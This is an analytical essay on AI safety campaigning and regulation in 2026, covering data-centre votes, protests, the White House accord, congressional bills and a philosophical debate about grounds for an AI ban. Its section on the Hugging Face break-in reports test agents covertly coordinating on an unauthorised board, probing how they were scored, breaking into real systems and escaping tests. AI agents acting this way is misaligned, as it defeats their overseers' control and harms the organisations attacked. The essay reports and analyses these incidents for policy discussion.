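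### Forty of 41 votes against data centres

On the same day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. CNBC counted ten states with measures to restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The swing to the Democrats explains this result less well. Ballot measures don't have party candidates, and 40 out of 41 is far more lopsided than any party's performance that day. But the figure overstates opposition in the country as a whole, because towns usually vote on data centres only when somebody nearby already objects to one.

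Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, the concentrated harms that Olson's theory predicts people will organise against. No AI safety group had found a comparable issue to raise with voters. ControlAI, which does not support moratoriums on data centres, could not easily claim credit for the result.

The votes still showed national politicians how much voters cared about the issue, which the polls could not. People had voted on a matter connected with AI, with jobs and tax revenue in their town at stake, and had rejected the industry almost everywhere.

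### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first responses from governments came before the midterms and mostly before the larger marches, and none of these events prompted them. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

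By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but Anthropic had connected them to the internet by mistake. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

The July break-in has most of the features of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, it had an identifiable victim, and it suggested that something worse could happen. But it drew little attention at first, and most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of it. Many more people were paying attention in September, when Coxon resigned and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned about the pace of development. The break-ins made Coxon's warning easier to believe, while he made more people notice them, so nobody can say how much each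 contributed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | PauseAI and Pull the Plug march in London |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 4 August | Press reports that Britain may regulate AI if voluntary measures fail |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
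| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower progress in AI capabilities |
| 29 September | AI companies and President Trump sign the White House accord |
| 20 October | Irreplaceable holds its walkout |
| 3 November | Midterm elections and data-centre votes |
| 21 November and 5 December | Marches to Downing Street |
| By 4 December | Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI are before members of Congress |

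### What the campaigners can claim

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments. Its name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. In December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

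The walkout and the midterms came after the accord and cannot have caused it, although the White House may have had the elections in mind. The February march took place seven months before the accord, in another country. The break-ins and the September warnings were much closer in time to the accord, and some of its signatories had just said publicly that they wanted to slow down. President Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax that same month, so the campaigners had apparently not persuaded him. He could sign because the accord did not require him to agree with them.

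Campaigners may have contributed more gradually. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a crisis mostly helps people who already have a proposal ready. California's SB 1047 had included outside audits two years earlier, and Illinois had made them compulsory in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. No published record connects either measure to the accord, but an official looking for something to ask of the companies in September already had that proposal available.

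The bill by Sanders and Casar looks much more like the campaigners' work. Sanders announced it as legislation to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, which is nearly what the Future of Life Institute demanded in its statement of October 2025 and its letter of March 2023. The two legislators acted five days before Coxon resigned, so his warning did not prompt them, though the break-in may have. The bill is the clearest sign of the campaigners' influence in Congress, but it has not become law.

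In Britain, the evidence fits more than one explanation. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* (2026), the government might regulate if voluntary safety measures with the companies failed. This came a few days after Fortune reported on the lawmakers who wanted ministers to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, and a few weeks after the break-in. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since asked for an AI act and an independent regulator, but on human rights grounds, which is not the argument PauseAI or ControlAI usually makes.

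Some authorities did name the incidents as their reason for acting. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests.

### Whether the federal proposals would notice a slow loss

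Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the three major proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would go further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

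None of the provisions that Transformer describes would measure a slow loss of human influence. An evaluator in the developer's office could see how the model behaves in tests, but not how few claims the benefits agency's staff still decide. The liability rule would not apply, because the software does what its makers and the agency intended. The accord's auditors would also miss the loss, because they will examine the companies' own controls.

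A limit on the growth of capabilities would be more useful, though only indirectly, by delaying the handover of work that today's models cannot yet do, in the agency or elsewhere. But a government would still have to decide when growth had gone too far, and it would presumably judge that by what models can do in tests rather than by how many institutions could manage without AI. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would likewise let the agency keep using a model it already had.

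The Department of Commerce would be a good place to keep such a record. It includes the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, and the Census Bureau, which asks businesses whether they use AI. Congress could order the two bureaus to publish labour's share of national income beside a yearly count of the decisions that federal agencies have handed to software. This would cost little and would not stop anybody from releasing a model, so companies would have less reason to fight it than almost anything in the three proposals. Transformer's account of the proposals does not mention it, probably because no victim or campaign group had asked for it.

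### Accidents or job losses as grounds for a lasting ban

If campaigners won a ban on the most advanced AI, governments would have to keep enforcing it after the initial alarm had faded. Philosophers have argued about what sort of harm would keep enough people in favour of a ban. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne proposed relying on accidents. According to Sterri and Skjelbred's reply, *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), the three argue that ordinary safety work may backfire, because preventing small accidents keeps the public complacent and makes a ban less likely. On this view, campaigners might do better to let accidents happen and use each one to argue for a ban on research into dangerous systems.

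Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to knowingly make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that this would work, because companies can call the fault behind a small accident a glitch and repair it, and a very large accident may come too late for a ban to help. There may also be no accident that could prompt a ban, if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to.

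Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on unemployment instead. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries at once, unions could organise across borders to demand a ban, and small businesses facing ruin might join them. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch. They also think allowing it is less wrong, since most people accept that a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives them proper notice. The ban would be meant to protect jobs, and any protection against extinction would be a side effect.

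The plan depends on rapid job losses. Sterri and Skjelbred write that gradual losses risk "forestalling mobilisation", because some workers find new jobs, governments placate the rest with small concessions, and people who fall behind blame themselves for not retraining. They therefore suggest, with some discomfort, that campaigners might in the short run oppose measures that soften the effects of automation, such as labour protections or a basic income. They admit that a wave of unemployment could also bring authoritarians to power or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. They also admit that a union is unlikely to trust allies who helped speed up the job losses, so some campaigners would have to do this quietly, and the plan might collapse if anyone found out.

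One objection is that AI may become dangerous before it has taken many jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that automation should come first, because developers need revenue from products to pay for the next model. Events in July 2026 weaken this reply, because agents were breaking into companies while economists still disagreed about whether AI had cost many people their jobs.

Sterri and Skjelbred's prediction about accidents was half right. Warning shots came without anyone deliberately allowing them, but the companies responded much as the two had expected, by fixing the fault. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited access to the internet, then resumed with stricter isolation. Five months of incidents had led to a voluntary accord, some lawsuits and several bills, but no ban.

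Sterri and Skjelbred do not discuss a problem that gradual disempowerment raises for the labour strategy. Unions can pressure governments because employers need their members, and automation removes that need. If the caseworkers' union at the benefits agency waits for job losses to make people angry, it will have fewer members to call out on strike and less work for them to withhold. Sterri and Skjelbred do allow that workers might act because they expect to lose their jobs. That would be far better for the union, which could strike while all its members were still employed, but it also removes the reason for letting automation go ahead first.

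Both strategies have the same weakness as a basis for a lasting ban. A government could respond to an accident with better isolation, or to job losses with generous compensation, and then drop the ban. A loss of influence would be harder to compensate, since the people receiving the payments would still depend on whoever decided to make them.

### Warnings about influence under other names

Some campaigners in 2026 were already describing parts of gradual disempowerment. The sign-up form for the February march, *March Against The Machines*, said that AI had begun to change "how we work", and also how people write, think and talk to each other. These changes fall under the economy and culture, two of the three areas in which Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence. The third is the state. In *Let People Control AI*, Pull the Plug complains of pressure on public services and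 of harm to people dealing with the social and justice systems. A placard at the October walkout in San Francisco read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech".

The campaigners' supporters may not think of job losses and extinction as parts of one process. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* presents an astrophysics student's expectation of extinction within about two years, job cuts at Microsoft and Barclays, and the electricity that data centres use as separate reasons to resist. One photograph shows a wheel that protesters made, which can be spun to land on "Humans Obsolete" or "Everyone Dies", among other outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues would say that the first could lead to the second.

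Data-centre campaigners come closer to the warning about gradual disempowerment than they may realise, because they are arguing about who gets to decide. A town that votes against a data centre is using influence it could lose if it accepted one and came to depend on it. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the world, gets a large part of its local tax revenue from them. On a small scale, it resembles states that live on oil and have less need of their citizens' taxes. The likeness is limited because Loudoun's residents can still vote their supervisors out, but a county that relies on data centres to fund its schools will find it expensive to refuse the next one. Opponents who talk only about water and noise leave out this argument, which would hold even without those problems.

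Nurses have made the most specific complaint. National Nurses United, one of the walkout's partners, has objected for several years that hospital software overrides nurses' judgement about patients. These nurses still have their jobs, and their warning is about who makes decisions, which they can see changing at work. A caseworker at the benefits agency could say the same in the first year. Hospital managers can reply that a union wants to protect its members, but a nurse can point to a particular patient and instruction, which a legislator can check.

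These campaigns' demands would help only partly. If a town blocks a data centre, the developer can build elsewhere, and the benefits agency will not change how it uses AI. Pull the Plug's citizens' assemblies are more promising, because a panel with binding powers could examine how a public service uses AI and require it to keep enough trained staff. However, no government has agreed to be bound by one. Pull the Plug planned a public meeting after the December march on the results of what it calls Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI.
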